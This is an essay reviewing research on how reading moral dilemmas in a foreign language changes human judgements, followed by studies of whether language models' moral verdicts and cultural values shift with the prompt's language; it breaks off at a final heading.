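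Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by including three Chinese master's theses, which don't need a journal editor's approval. The theses' results for personal dilemmas ranged from slightly negative to above 1.1. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues considered three papers that had not been peer reviewed, and one met their other criteria. In that paper, highly proficient speakers showed no effect and intermediate speakers showed a non-significant tendency.

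Suppose that reading in a foreign language raises the share of people who push from 20 to 31 percent, and that every experiment tests 100 people in each language. Only about 43 percent of the experiments would then find a significant effect, so the mixed record among highly proficient speakers is close to what a steady 11-point effect would produce. The 90 percent success rate among intermediate speakers is harder to explain. It would take an effect of about 21 points, roughly twice the pooled estimate, or a number of unpublished experiments that found no significant effect, or both.

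A registered report avoids much of this problem because the journal reviews the plan, and normally commits to publishing, before anyone collects data. Hu and colleagues used this format with Americans who grew up speaking only English and later became fluent in Spanish. In the first study, 91 people judged 24 dilemmas in English and 59 judged them in Spanish. Half the dilemmas were personal. The odds ratio for language was 0.98, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.38, and the personal dilemmas showed no sign of a larger effect. A second study of 121 people, with a different set of dilemmas, also found no significant difference in moral inclinations between the two languages.

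The researchers chose their sample size to detect Stankovic's odds ratio of 1.64. Their first result is evidence against a shift that large in speakers like these, but they could have missed an odds ratio of 1.34. The effect is also least reliable in people like their participants, who rated their Spanish at 5.5 out of 7 on average, or about 75 percent on the scale that Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues use. All participants had to pass a comprehension test in the assigned language before continuing.

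Hu and colleagues nevertheless take their results, together with a list of null, mixed and reversed findings up to 2025, as a sign of publication bias. The list overstates the evidence against the effect. It counts Teitelbaum Dorfman's review as a null result, although that review finds a consistent effect in intermediate speakers. It counts Wong and Ng as a reversed result, but Hu and colleagues' own introduction cites them in support of the effect. Published null results are also rather weak evidence that null results go unpublished. The registered report itself is better evidence, since the journal accepted the plan before the results were known.

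### How many people would change their verdict

The best-supported claim is that students who learned a foreign language at school, and speak it moderately well, are more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the story in that language. The increase is probably between 5 and 15 percentage points. A study would need about 330 people in each language to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 31 percent, and nearly 1,500 to detect a rise from 20 to 25. Most of the experiments in these meta-analyses had 100 or fewer. For yes-or-no answers to the switch dilemma, the best estimate of the effect is close to zero.

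The effect may not extend to all personal dilemmas. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues review a study of Chinese speakers of English in which it appeared in the footbridge dilemma but not across 22 personal dilemmas taken together. They suspect some of the 22 weren't real dilemmas, since one involved killing your grandmother for refusing a gift.

In every experiment that Del Maschio and colleagues pooled, one group answered in their native language and another in a foreign one. Comparing separate groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers, and the framing studies that Demaree-Cotton reviewed have the same limit. A rise from 20 to 31 percent is compatible with anywhere from 11 to 51 percent of people changing their answers.

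People's judgments also vary when the language doesn't change. Hu and colleagues had everyone judge each dilemma twice in the same language, first quickly and then with as much time as they wanted. In their first study, the odds of a reversal were more than twice as high in Spanish as in English. In their second, people reversed about 6 percent of their decisions.

Hardly anyone has to decide whether to push a man off a bridge. Zhu and colleagues separately pooled 13 results on everyday moral judgements, which are closer to the daughter's decision about the letter. The average effect was 0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so it is unclear whether language affects such judgements.

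## Why a foreign language changes moral judgement, and which judgement to trust

Psychologists have proposed versions of three explanations for why a foreign language changes someone's moral judgement. The language may make her calmer and fairer, in which case her answer in it may be better than the one she would give in her native language. It may make her forget a rule she accepts, which probably makes her answer worse. Or she may misunderstand the story she is asked to judge, in which case we can learn little from her answer.

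### Thinking more or feeling less

Costa and colleagues explained their footbridge results with a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In this theory, a quick emotional reaction makes us object to pushing the man, while slower reasoning leads us to conclude that five lives outweigh one. A foreign language could make people more willing to push him either by prompting more reasoning or by weakening the emotion. *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect* (2016) argued that it prompts more reasoning.

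If that were right, people should also reason better about other things in a foreign language. *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices* (Hayakawa, 2017) reviews studies that tested this with trick questions. For example, if a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but ten is tempting. In two studies, people did no better on such questions in a foreign language. In a third, researchers asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and people using a foreign language were less likely to notice that it was Noah, not Moses.

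Weaker emotion seems the more plausible explanation at first. Hayakawa cites evidence that taboo words and reprimands produce stronger bodily reactions in a person's native language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, using answers from 152 Chinese students who had learned English. In English, 22 percent approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with 10 percent in Chinese. Approval of flipping the switch was 57 percent in English and 56 percent in Chinese.

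The students also rated how upset, worried and sad each story made them. Average distress was 5.38 out of 7 in Chinese and 4.88 in English, and the drop was about the same for both dilemmas, although only the footbridge judgements changed. If weaker feelings had caused that change, controlling for each student's distress should have shrunk the effect of language. The effect went only from 1.41 to 1.40 points on a seven-point permissibility scale. The students also found the switch dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the footbridge as the emotional case.

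This is good evidence against a simple version of the emotional explanation. But the students rated their feelings after they had judged, and being upset, worried or sad differs from recoiling at the thought of pushing someone. *Some Challenges for Research on Emotion and Moral Judgment* criticises the whole literature on similar grounds, saying that researchers often use partial measures of emotion and have no clear idea of what a neutral state would be.

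*What language does your heart speak?* (2023) let people describe their emotions in their own words and again found no sign that emotion explained the effect. However, the analysis considered only whether someone reported an emotion, so it couldn't detect a strong feeling becoming a weak one. In a dilemma about giving up one child to save another, 91 percent of Spanish speakers reported an emotion in Spanish and 68 percent in English, so emotion is hard to rule out. Hayakawa found some support for a related idea, that people picture the scene less vividly in a foreign language. Less vivid images partly explained the changes in judgement.

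### Forgotten rules, distance and misunderstanding

Geipel and colleagues think a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to bring to mind. Children learn many of these rules as prohibitions, and people may recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. "Don't push people" might therefore come to mind less readily in a language learned at school. Children aren't taught a rule against flipping switches, which would explain why a foreign language doesn't change people's judgements in the switch dilemma.

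They proposed this explanation after a study of German speakers who knew English. In one story, someone short of money finds a rich person's wallet and considers keeping the cash. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), participants rated keeping it 1.90 on average in German and 2.42 in English. Keeping the money saves nobody, so a greater concern for the common good can't explain the difference.

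Geipel and colleagues' result for the crying baby dilemma is less convincing. In this dilemma, a parent must smother a baby or soldiers will hear it and kill everyone in hiding, including the baby. They report no effect of language and suggest this is because the baby would die anyway. But the ratings differed between languages by 0.45 points, almost as much as for the wallet (0.52), and with about 70 participants they found no significant variation in the effect across the four moral dilemmas. In *What language does your heart speak?*, the share of Spanish speakers willing to smother the baby rose from 21 percent in Spanish to 46 percent in English.

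The same paper also tested a more ordinary rule. People imagined that their best friend had committed a crime and that the police had accused someone innocent. In Spanish, 94 percent said they would tell the police what they knew, compared with 63 percent in English. But language made no significant difference to whether people would confess to cheating on a partner. *The effect of foreign language and psychological distance on moral judgment* (Yavuz, Küntay and Brouwer, 2023) also found no effect of language among Turkish speakers of English, whether they read trolley stories or realistic ones. So if using a foreign language makes people less aware of moral rules, it doesn't do so for every rule or every person.

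Psychological distance is another possible explanation. A Spanish speaker who reads the footbridge dilemma in English may imagine foreigners on the tracks and care less about them. Hayakawa reports that Corey and colleagues tested this by telling Spanish speakers whether the people in the story were Spanish or American, and the foreign-language effect appeared either way. Distance could also mean that the whole event feels remote or unlikely. Yavuz and colleagues found that this kind of distance affected judgements but the language did not, so a foreign language doesn't necessarily create such distance.

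Poor comprehension is the least interesting explanation and the hardest to rule out. Random guessing can't explain Costa's results, because it would have lowered approval of diverting the trolley in the switch dilemma. But a reader can follow the plot and still miss how serious an injury is or who would have died anyway. Researchers need stories in which such details should change the answer to detect these misunderstandings.

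### Separating two reasons for accepting harm

In the footbridge dilemma, someone who pushes the man may care more than others about saving lives or may care less about harming him. A technique called process dissociation separates these two explanations by adding stories in which the harm does little good. In Hayakawa's example, one could kill a person to spare five others a mild injury. This story is congruent, because concern for outcomes and aversion to harm are both reasons not to kill. The usual version, with five lives at stake, is incongruent, because the two conflict.

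The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. She then rejects the harm in congruent stories and accepts it in incongruent ones. When outcomes don't decide, aversion to harm makes her reject it in both kinds of story with probability D. Otherwise she accepts it in both. So

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

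U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U).

The table applies these formulas to some invented rejection rates.

| Reader | Congruent | Incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Foreign language, weaker aversion to harm | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| Foreign language, guessing a fifth of the time | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
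| Foreign language, more tolerant only of pointless harm | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

When people's aversion to harm weakens, the share who accept sacrificing one person to save several rises from 40 to 50 percent, even though nobody cares more about outcomes. An experimenter who used only the footbridge dilemma would call these people more utilitarian.

Real results have looked different. Hayakawa reports six experiments, also published in a journal as *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, with 1,277 native speakers of German, English or Spanish. Each person judged ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas. In the foreign language, D and U were each lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Acceptance of harm in the incongruent dilemmas hardly changed (d = 0.01), so the experiments didn't reproduce the effect they were designed to explain. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018), in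 *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language*, also found that both tendencies fell.

Hayakawa concludes that people feel less in a foreign language, not that they think more. The fall in U counts against the idea that they care more about outcomes. But these six experiments didn't measure feelings, and the falls in U and D may both come from a single change in people's answers. If people reject the usual sacrifice as often as before but reject pointless harm less often, the formulas give lower values for both U and D, as in the last row of the table. Judging by the averages, the main change was that people were more willing to approve of killing someone for very little benefit.

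Guessing could produce much the same pattern. If people reject the usual sacrifice half the time in their native language, guessing would leave that rate unchanged and pull their rejection of pointless harm down toward one half. Hayakawa excluded people who failed a reading question or couldn't translate one of the dilemmas, so serious misunderstanding is unlikely. Still, U fell reliably in three experiments, and in two it fell further among people who spoke the foreign language less well. She suggests that the effort of reading left participants less able to weigh outcomes.

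### Adding a preference for doing nothing

Refusing to push the man also means doing nothing, and some people may simply prefer not to act. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe the CNI model, which separates this general preference for inaction (I) from two moral concerns, sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to norms (N).

The model needs four versions of each story. In one set, a hospital director is treating a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the choice is whether to give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the choice is whether to take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that would save her, at the risk of spreading the virus.

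In the model, a person bases her answer on consequences with probability C. If she doesn't, she bases it on norms with probability N. If she uses neither, she chooses inaction with probability I. The last column shows how often she would act if C were 0.3, N were 0.4 and I were 0.6.

| Action | The virus | Consequences favour | Norms favour | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Deadly to others | Acting | Not acting | 47% |
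| Give the fatal drug | Causes cramps | Not acting | Not acting | 17% |
| Send her home | Causes cramps | Acting | Acting | 75% |
| Send her home | Deadly to others | Not acting | Acting | 45% |

A researcher can work backwards from such percentages to the scores. For example, making the virus deadly raises the chance of giving the drug by 30 points, and that rise is C. In practice, researchers fit the model to all four rates at once. Gawronski and Ng report that people's C and N scores were fairly stable over a month, with correlations above 0.8, but their I scores were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.41.

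Białek and colleagues used this model in 2019 with Polish speakers who read the dilemmas in Polish, English, German, Spanish or French. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reports that both C and N were lower in a foreign language in that study, and that people were no more utilitarian overall. Guessing would also lower C and N, so the CNI model doesn't rule out poor comprehension as an explanation.

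Nadarevic and colleagues then ran two experiments with German speakers of English, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first, 64 people judged eight dilemmas in all four versions. In English, 4 percent would push the man, compared with 17 percent in German. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. None of the three scores differed significantly between languages.

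In the second experiment, 505 people each judged one version of four dilemmas. This time C was significantly higher in English, the opposite of what Białek's team had found, but the model fitted the combined answers poorly, so the result is hard to interpret. Language had a significant effect on only one individual dilemma, about torturing a suspected kidnapper to find missing children, which 72 percent approved of in English and 54 percent in German (p = 0.049). Answers to that dilemma had leaned the same way in the first experiment, but one result this close to the threshold is unremarkable among twelve such comparisons.

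Comprehension scores were similar in both languages, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the usual effect was missing. Small samples might explain it, since the first experiment had less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a change in U or D as small as earlier studies suggest. German is also close to English, and Nadarevic and colleagues cite the meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues, which found an effect near zero for similar languages. They add that judging many dilemmas in a row may dull emotional reactions in any language. This could explain why studies using these models rarely reproduce the effect. It also means that these studies may not measure how a person responds to reading about the footbridge once.

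Dias Costa (2026) tries to reconcile the findings in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*. In her view, a foreign language weakens both the rule against harm and the concern for saving more people, but the rule loses more in the footbridge dilemma because it starts out stronger there. If the rule has a strength of 8 and the concern for saving five people has a strength of 4, reducing each by a quarter leaves 6 and 3, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. More people then choose to push the man, although nobody cares more about saving the five.

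This explains the footbridge result well, but the switch result is harder to explain. Most readers of the switch dilemma are more concerned with saving the five people, so weakening both concerns equally should make fewer of them divert the trolley. But in Costa's second experiment, 80 percent diverted it in either language. The account fits better if a foreign language weakens concern for rules in particular, which is close to the explanation Geipel and colleagues gave.

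### Which judgement to trust

Some people recommend deliberately thinking in a foreign language. McFarlane, Cipolletti Perez and Weissglass (2020), in *Thinking in a Non-native Language*, consider using it as a "nudge" toward better decisions. They cite a study in which people objected less to drinking recycled water when they thought about it in a foreign language. If the water is clean, the disgust is a bias, and the foreign-language judgement is better. It is also better in the disease problem, where people should not change their minds because someone counts deaths instead of survivors.

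The case of the friend's crime supports the opposite conclusion. A native Spanish speaker who would let an innocent person go to prison when she reads the story in English, but not when she reads it in Spanish, hasn't learned anything from the English version that makes prison less bad. If she accepts the same rule in both languages but it comes to mind less easily in English, her judgement in Spanish is better. If reading in English only adds random mistakes, the change isn't evidence for either answer. She should reread the story in the language she understands best.

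McFarlane and colleagues discuss a theory that using a foreign language may disrupt people's ability to monitor their own thinking and sense when an intuition needs checking. This disruption improves their judgement if it makes them question a misleading intuition, but worsens it if the intuition was sound. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, a recent review, likewise reports fewer emotional biases in some contexts and less sensitivity to social norms in others.

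The footbridge dilemma is harder because people disagree about whether reluctance to push the man is a bias. A utilitarian can say that this reluctance makes us let four more people die than necessary. Others think that using the man's body to stop the trolley wrongs him, and that our reluctance responds to that wrong. Dias Costa objects that calling the foreign-language answer more rational assumes the utilitarian is right. She is correct, but calling the native-language answer wiser because fewer people push would equally assume the utilitarian is wrong.

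She also argues that emotions give us moral information. People with damage to a frontal brain region involved in emotion can appear more rational in some contexts but struggle badly with social and moral reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat all feeling as noise, but it doesn't show that the feeling about pushing the man is reliable, since feelings can also mislead us, as disgust at clean water does.

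Boaz Keysar, who worked on many of these experiments, suggests that language could affect doctors' decisions. In UChicago News' *Communicating in a foreign language takes emotion out of decision-making*, he says that stronger emotional engagement may be preferable in some medical cases and not in others. The same could be true of patients' families. Suppose the daughter wants to hide her father's diagnosis when she thinks about it in Chinese and to tell him when she thinks in English. She could ask what she noticed in each language. Perhaps in Chinese she remembered promising never to make him discuss his illness, while in English she realised that she was partly protecting herself from a painful conversation. Both the promise and her motive are relevant, whichever language she uses to decide.

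Dias Costa worries that reasons like the promise get lost when people explain themselves in a second language, because duties are harder to put into words than numbers. She predicts that people will give thinner justifications even when their decision stays the same, though she hasn't tested this. She advises hospital ethics committees to let relatives state their reasons in their own language before anyone translates, and to record the reasons separately from the decision.

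### What this means for AI

The evidence from humans gives little reason to vary a model's values by language. The effect depends on whether a language is foreign to the reader, not on which language it is. Hayakawa points out that English speakers become more willing to push the man when using Spanish, and Spanish speakers become more willing when using English. A model whose answers favored pushing him more often in Spanish would therefore resemble people who learned Spanish at school more than people who grew up with it. The model also usually can't determine which kind of person is writing.

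The evidence shows that moral judgement can depend on language even in people who understand the question well, but it doesn't show which answer is right, or that a model should give the same verdict in every language. Asking users in their native language is a sensible default for a developer who wants to learn what they think, because they understand that language best, but it doesn't make their answers correct.

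The explanations also apply poorly to AI models. A model has no mother tongue in the relevant sense, because it didn't grow up with one language and study another later, so weaker childhood associations can't explain why its judgement changes. Its training text might discuss rules more in one language than in another, but that would be a different cause and would need evidence from models. Misunderstanding is the easiest explanation to apply, since a model may have seen far less text in one language and may miss details there.

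The experimental methods are more useful to AI researchers than the explanations. Suppose a model approves of pushing the man more often in Bangla than in English. A researcher could also ask, in both languages, whether to push him to spare five people some bruises. If the model approves of that more often in Bangla too, it is not simply giving more weight to saving lives. The researcher should then check whether the model understood the story before asking whose values it has adopted.

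## Whether models' moral judgements change with language, and whether they follow the speakers

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 ethical dilemmas in six languages. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), they found that the models' biases depended on the language, most of all in languages with little training text.

Another early test, MultiTP, compared models' choices with people's in more than 100 languages. It built on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' choices matched people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Larger models share people's overall preferences in these dilemmas but apply them almost without exception, whereas people are more divided.

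A model that always sides with the majority of a language's speakers can make a small difference between two groups of speakers look large. Suppose 55 percent of one language's speakers would spare the pedestrians, compared with 45 percent of another's. The model would give opposite answers in the two languages every time.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a model judges a dilemma differently in Chinese than in English, it may have read the dilemma differently or reasoned about it differently. Most tests change the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together, so they don't show which happened. Li and colleagues varied the two separately, giving models each dilemma in English and in Chinese and telling them to reason in one language or the other, in all four combinations.

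The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese test of moral judgement, which the researchers rewrote in the same first-person style. For each dilemma, the model had to judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Nine models completed all four language combinations, and four others completed only the two in which the languages matched. Two of these four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

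In one Reddit story, a woman learns from her husband's background check that her brother has a secret daughter, and she tells their parents. When everything was in English, the verdict was that she was at fault for violating her brother's privacy, but when everything was in Chinese, it was that she was not at fault because she had acted out of concern for "family truth and responsibility".

Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of writers a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language r. Li and colleagues measure the two effects like this:

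story effect = ½ × ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| )

The model with the largest reasoning effect was Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu. It condemned these shares of the Reddit writers:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
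|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The rate changes by less than 3 points down a column and by more than 20 along a row. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average story effect of 3.5 points on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

These averages don't match the paper's table of verdicts. Applying the formulas to that table gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 points and a story effect of 7.2 for the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning effect is still larger, but it is about 1.6 times the story effect for the Reddit dilemmas and 3 times for the Chinese ones, instead of twice for both. Some entries in the table may also be wrong. Grok's condemnation rate moves by more than 19 points when only the reasoning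 language changes, although according to the paper this change flips just 12 percent of Grok's verdicts.

Changing the story's language flips individual verdicts at least as often as changing the reasoning language. Changing only the story's language flipped an average of 18 percent of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas and 16 percent on the Chinese ones, while changing only the reasoning language flipped 18 and 13 percent. The reasoning language probably shifts the total more because the instruction to reason in Chinese mostly pushes verdicts toward leniency, whereas a Chinese story makes a model harsher on some writers and more lenient on others, and these changes largely cancel out.

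Changing both languages together flipped about 20 percent of verdicts. Li and colleagues ran each test once, at temperature 0, so they don't know how many verdicts would flip if they repeated the tests without changing the languages.

The larger effect also may not be purely a reasoning-language effect, because the instruction told the model both that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese and that it "thinks exclusively" in that language. Some models ignored the second part. Ernie never reasoned in English when told to do so on the Chinese dilemmas, yet it condemned 43.6 percent of writers under that instruction and 31.5 percent under the Chinese one. The language of its reasoning can't explain that gap, but being cast as a native English speaker might. Among the six models that nearly always complied, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the story effect 3.5, a much less striking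 difference in the same direction.

### More lenient than whom?

Nearly all the models were more lenient than people. Reddit users condemned 53.6 percent of the writers, while the average model condemned 39.6 percent. Nine of the 13 models became even more lenient when everything was in Chinese. The study can't show whether they had picked up a more forgiving Chinese attitude, because it didn't collect Chinese readers' judgements of the Reddit quarrels. The human figure for the Chinese dilemmas, 50 percent, comes from converting the correct answers of a multiple-choice test into verdicts, so it is weak evidence of how harsh Chinese readers are.

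Li and colleagues also had five language models score each story for concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority, and then checked which concerns predicted condemnation. The ranking of these concerns was similar across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. So the models appear to apply similar priorities in Chinese but to condemn less. This is in tension with the paper's claim that Chinese reasoning brings in "genuinely different moral frameworks". That claim is based on three stories that the team selected because the verdict flipped.

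Another possible explanation is that the models' reasoning was only about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Li and colleagues compare the change in verdicts to the foreign-language effect, but the direction is wrong for some of the models. Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, yet they were more lenient on the Reddit writers in Chinese. If either language is foreign to them, it is presumably English, though they may well have trained on more English than Chinese.

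### Some questions divide a model by language

The size of the shift depends heavily on the question. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) ask whether a multilingual model is like one person who speaks many languages or a crowd of people who each speak one. They used 24 questions in eight languages from the European Values Study, a survey that humans had already translated. Each question had five possible answers, such as "strongly agree".

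To separate the effect of language from that of trivial details in the prompt, the researchers put the five answers in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three different ways, which made 720 versions of every question in each language. Most of the more than 30 models were very inconsistent across these versions. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 20 percent. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59 percent of the time, or 77 percent if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer.

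In all eight languages, the most common answer from each of the seven models was that employers should not favour men over women. The models also agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents, except that one model was neutral in one language. But their answers varied by language on whether people have a duty to have children, whether work should come before leisure, and whether children have a duty to look after sick parents. On the last question, Qwen2.5 7B agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three, while Llama 3.1 70B agreed in all eight.

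For all seven models, the language was more informative about the answer than the order of the options was, after correcting for there being far more orders than languages, so prompt noise alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. Labat and colleagues suspect that developers' training against discriminatory answers makes models uniform across languages on gender and sexuality but doesn't address questions about work and family. If so, a request like the daughter's letter, which is about what a child owes a dying parent, is among those where answers vary more with language.

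How much a question leaves open also affects how much models' judgements differ between languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had models rate the acceptability of actions in short stories in nine languages. Some stories included an explicit statement that an institution, such as a court or a public office, had failed. Others left this unclear, and a third group involved only personal relationships. Ratings differed most between languages when the failure was unclear. When it was explicit, they differed no more than in the personal stories.

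When a story leaves out whether the police can be trusted, someone writing in Danish may reasonably assume more trust than someone writing in Bengali. This could justify some of the differences between languages, but the models' ratings didn't follow that pattern closely. They were most permissive in Hindi, although Bengali speakers have the most corrupt institutions by the study's measure. The more useful lesson is that stating the facts removed the extra disagreement. One would hope for the same result if the daughter named the hospital in both versions of her request.

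### Whether the answers move toward the speakers' views

Defenders of variation care whether these changes bring a model closer to the people who speak the language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested this with 63 survey questions, ten models and 11 languages. They matched each language with a country, such as Portuguese with Brazil, and asked every question 12 times.

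In one condition, the prompt's language was the only cue to a culture. In another, the prompt was in English, with an instruction to answer as, say, a Turkish person. A third combined the two. The researchers then compared the models' answers with national scores on six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe cultures, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal). A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers differ between countries exactly as the human scores do.

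| What points to the culture | Individualism | Power distance | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language only | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| The language and a named nationality | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| A named nationality, in English | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

No single correlation means much here, because two unrelated sets of 11 scores will have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. The averages across ten models are more informative. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but it hardly brought them closer to the country's values. The models evidently have some information about those values, because their answers match them better when the prompt names the nationality, but they make little use of it when the language is the only cue. Oddly, the match was worse when the prompt named the nationality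 and was also in the local language than when it only named the nationality, and the study doesn't settle why.

 

Naming a nationality also brought out stereotypes, as it did for Veselovsky and colleagues, so the 0.53 is not strong evidence of cultural understanding. A stereotype can match a country's average and still insult most of the people who live there. One model, answering as a Russian, several times began with "Comrade, my answer is". Another, asked as a Dutch person about the ideal job, said it would be leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories.

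Sexual morality is a partial exception to the weak effect of language. When language was the only cue, the models' answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable correlated with national opinion at 0.50, averaged over the six models for which the researchers could calculate it. For prostitution, the correlation was 0.46. But the models' answers on homosexuality varied far less between countries than people's did. The spread relative to the average answer was 0.10 among models and 0.59 among people.

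Some of the variation between languages may also come from the survey's official translations. The English question is about "having casual sex", the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage, and the German one is about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. A person could reasonably answer these questions differently.

Whatever the language, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This held for models from American, European and Chinese companies. Pourdavood found a similar result for Claude, whose answers were nearest to the German and Dutch averages.

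### Better language skills, and steadier answers

*Multilingual != Multicultural* tested whether the problem fades as models get better at other languages, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without saying where those people lived, and compared the share in favour with real surveys. This better reflects a model's default assumptions than asking for its own opinion does.

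Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the speakers more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched the speakers less well. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans more closely than they matched the Dutch. Three did the same in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The best matches reached only about 0.4.

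How consistently a model answered was a better predictor of the match than its language skills. That is partly arithmetic. Random variation in either set of answers lowers the correlation between them, roughly as follows:

observed match ≈ true match × √(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey)

Suppose a model's answers to repeated questions correlate with each other at 0.36, and the survey's at 0.81. A model whose underlying values matched the population perfectly would then score only 0.54. So a score of 0.4 may reflect a fairly good match, and a newer model may score higher simply because its answers are steadier.

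### Verdicts that differ for similar reasons

Surveys measure general attitudes, but *One Model, Many Morals* tested judgements of particular cases, using 13 open models and six languages. For one of its four sets of dilemmas, people had judged the cases in their own language, so translation couldn't favour English. The scores below show how well the models agreed with the local majority, where 1 is perfect agreement.

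| Language | Agreement with local verdicts |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

English speakers got answers much closer to their own community's judgement than Hindi speakers did. If the models were adapting to their users, these scores should be roughly equal. A clash of values probably doesn't fully explain the Hindi score, which is lower than the 0.5 or so that tossing a coin between two verdicts would get. A model that scores this low may be misreading the dilemmas, failing to give a usable answer, or giving the same verdict nearly every time.

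The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. In Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, the models appealed most often to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. In Hindi, they appealed most often to duty. They also agreed least with the speakers in Hindi, which counts against reading the appeals to duty as adaptation to Indian values.

This part of the study has less evidence behind it than the rest. The reasoning came from one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and another language model classified it, although an expert who checked 40 samples mostly agreed with the classifications. The researchers also tested whether the models' choices reflected the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, they found no significant link between the choices and any of those values. In English and Spanish, a concern for fairness predicted the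 models' choices in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as a cultural difference.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

People ask chatbots whether to take a job or what is wrong with an essay, and rarely ask them to rate homosexuality on a ten-point scale. Anthropic studied 309,815 conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task of this everyday kind, drawn equally from three models and from the 20 languages most common on its website. Claude checked each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and labelled those it found. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and arranged them along four axes.

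The four axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor (including admitting uncertainty) to execution (delivering a polished and confident result). Together they capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values, so those values could differ between two languages in many ways that the axes don't show.

People who write in different languages also ask for different things. If Hindi speakers more often wanted comfort, Claude would look warmer in Hindi without treating anyone differently. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and differences remained. The largest were in how Claude balanced warmth against rigor and candor against execution. Claude was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English and, in Dutch, most willing to admit errors.

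The largest difference Anthropic reports between its models is 0.24 standard deviations, for Opus 4.7's lean toward caution. With a shift of that size, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would lean more toward caution than a random one from the whole sample about 57 percent of the time. Anthropic calls these differences small relative to the variation between conversations. If languages differ by similar amounts, no single user would notice, but across millions of conversations, speakers of one language would get noticeably more criticism than speakers of another.

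Anthropic imagines two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Claude leans toward warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian, so they may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is. The study didn't run this comparison or measure any effect on users. Claude also did the labelling, and it may have counted ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. An independent check by Hindi and Russian readers would help.

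### Why one test found almost no difference

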